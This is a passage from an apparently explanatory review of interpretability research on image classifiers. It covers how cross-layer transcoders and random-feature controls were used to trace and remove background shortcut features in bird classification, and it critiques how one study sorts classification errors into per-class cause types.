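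That starting value comes from *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, a follow-up by three members of the same team (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026). They replaced the autoencoders with cross-layer transcoders, which learn features that together reproduce the output of a transformer's feed-forward parts. For individual images, they scored links by gradient times activation instead of zero-masking. They traced one circuit from pictures with water backgrounds and another from pictures with land backgrounds, then set every feature that appeared in only one circuit to its average value.

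| Features replaced | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Chosen with a sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Chosen with cross-layer transcoders | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Random, from the highly active ones | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The random control removed features that were also highly active, and GCC's silencing experiments lack a control of this kind. Removing those features made the network favour "landbird", so the rise to 0.71 isn't a general effect of removing active features. But Chen and colleagues report only two of the four combinations of bird and background. If their edit also made the network favour "waterbird", accuracy would fall most on landbirds in front of water, one of the two combinations they don't report.

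Li and colleagues also studied errors on a larger scale than the schipperke audit. They compared the features on correctly and incorrectly classified pictures, using about 1,900 failures from 38 classes, and sorted the causes into seven types, such as background shortcuts and confusion of a part with the whole. Their percentages are all multiples of 1/38, so they seem to have assigned one cause to each class. The most common type accounts for 23.7%, or nine classes. One cause per class is a coarse summary, since one picture of a canoe might be misclassified because of the paddle and another because of the surrounding water.
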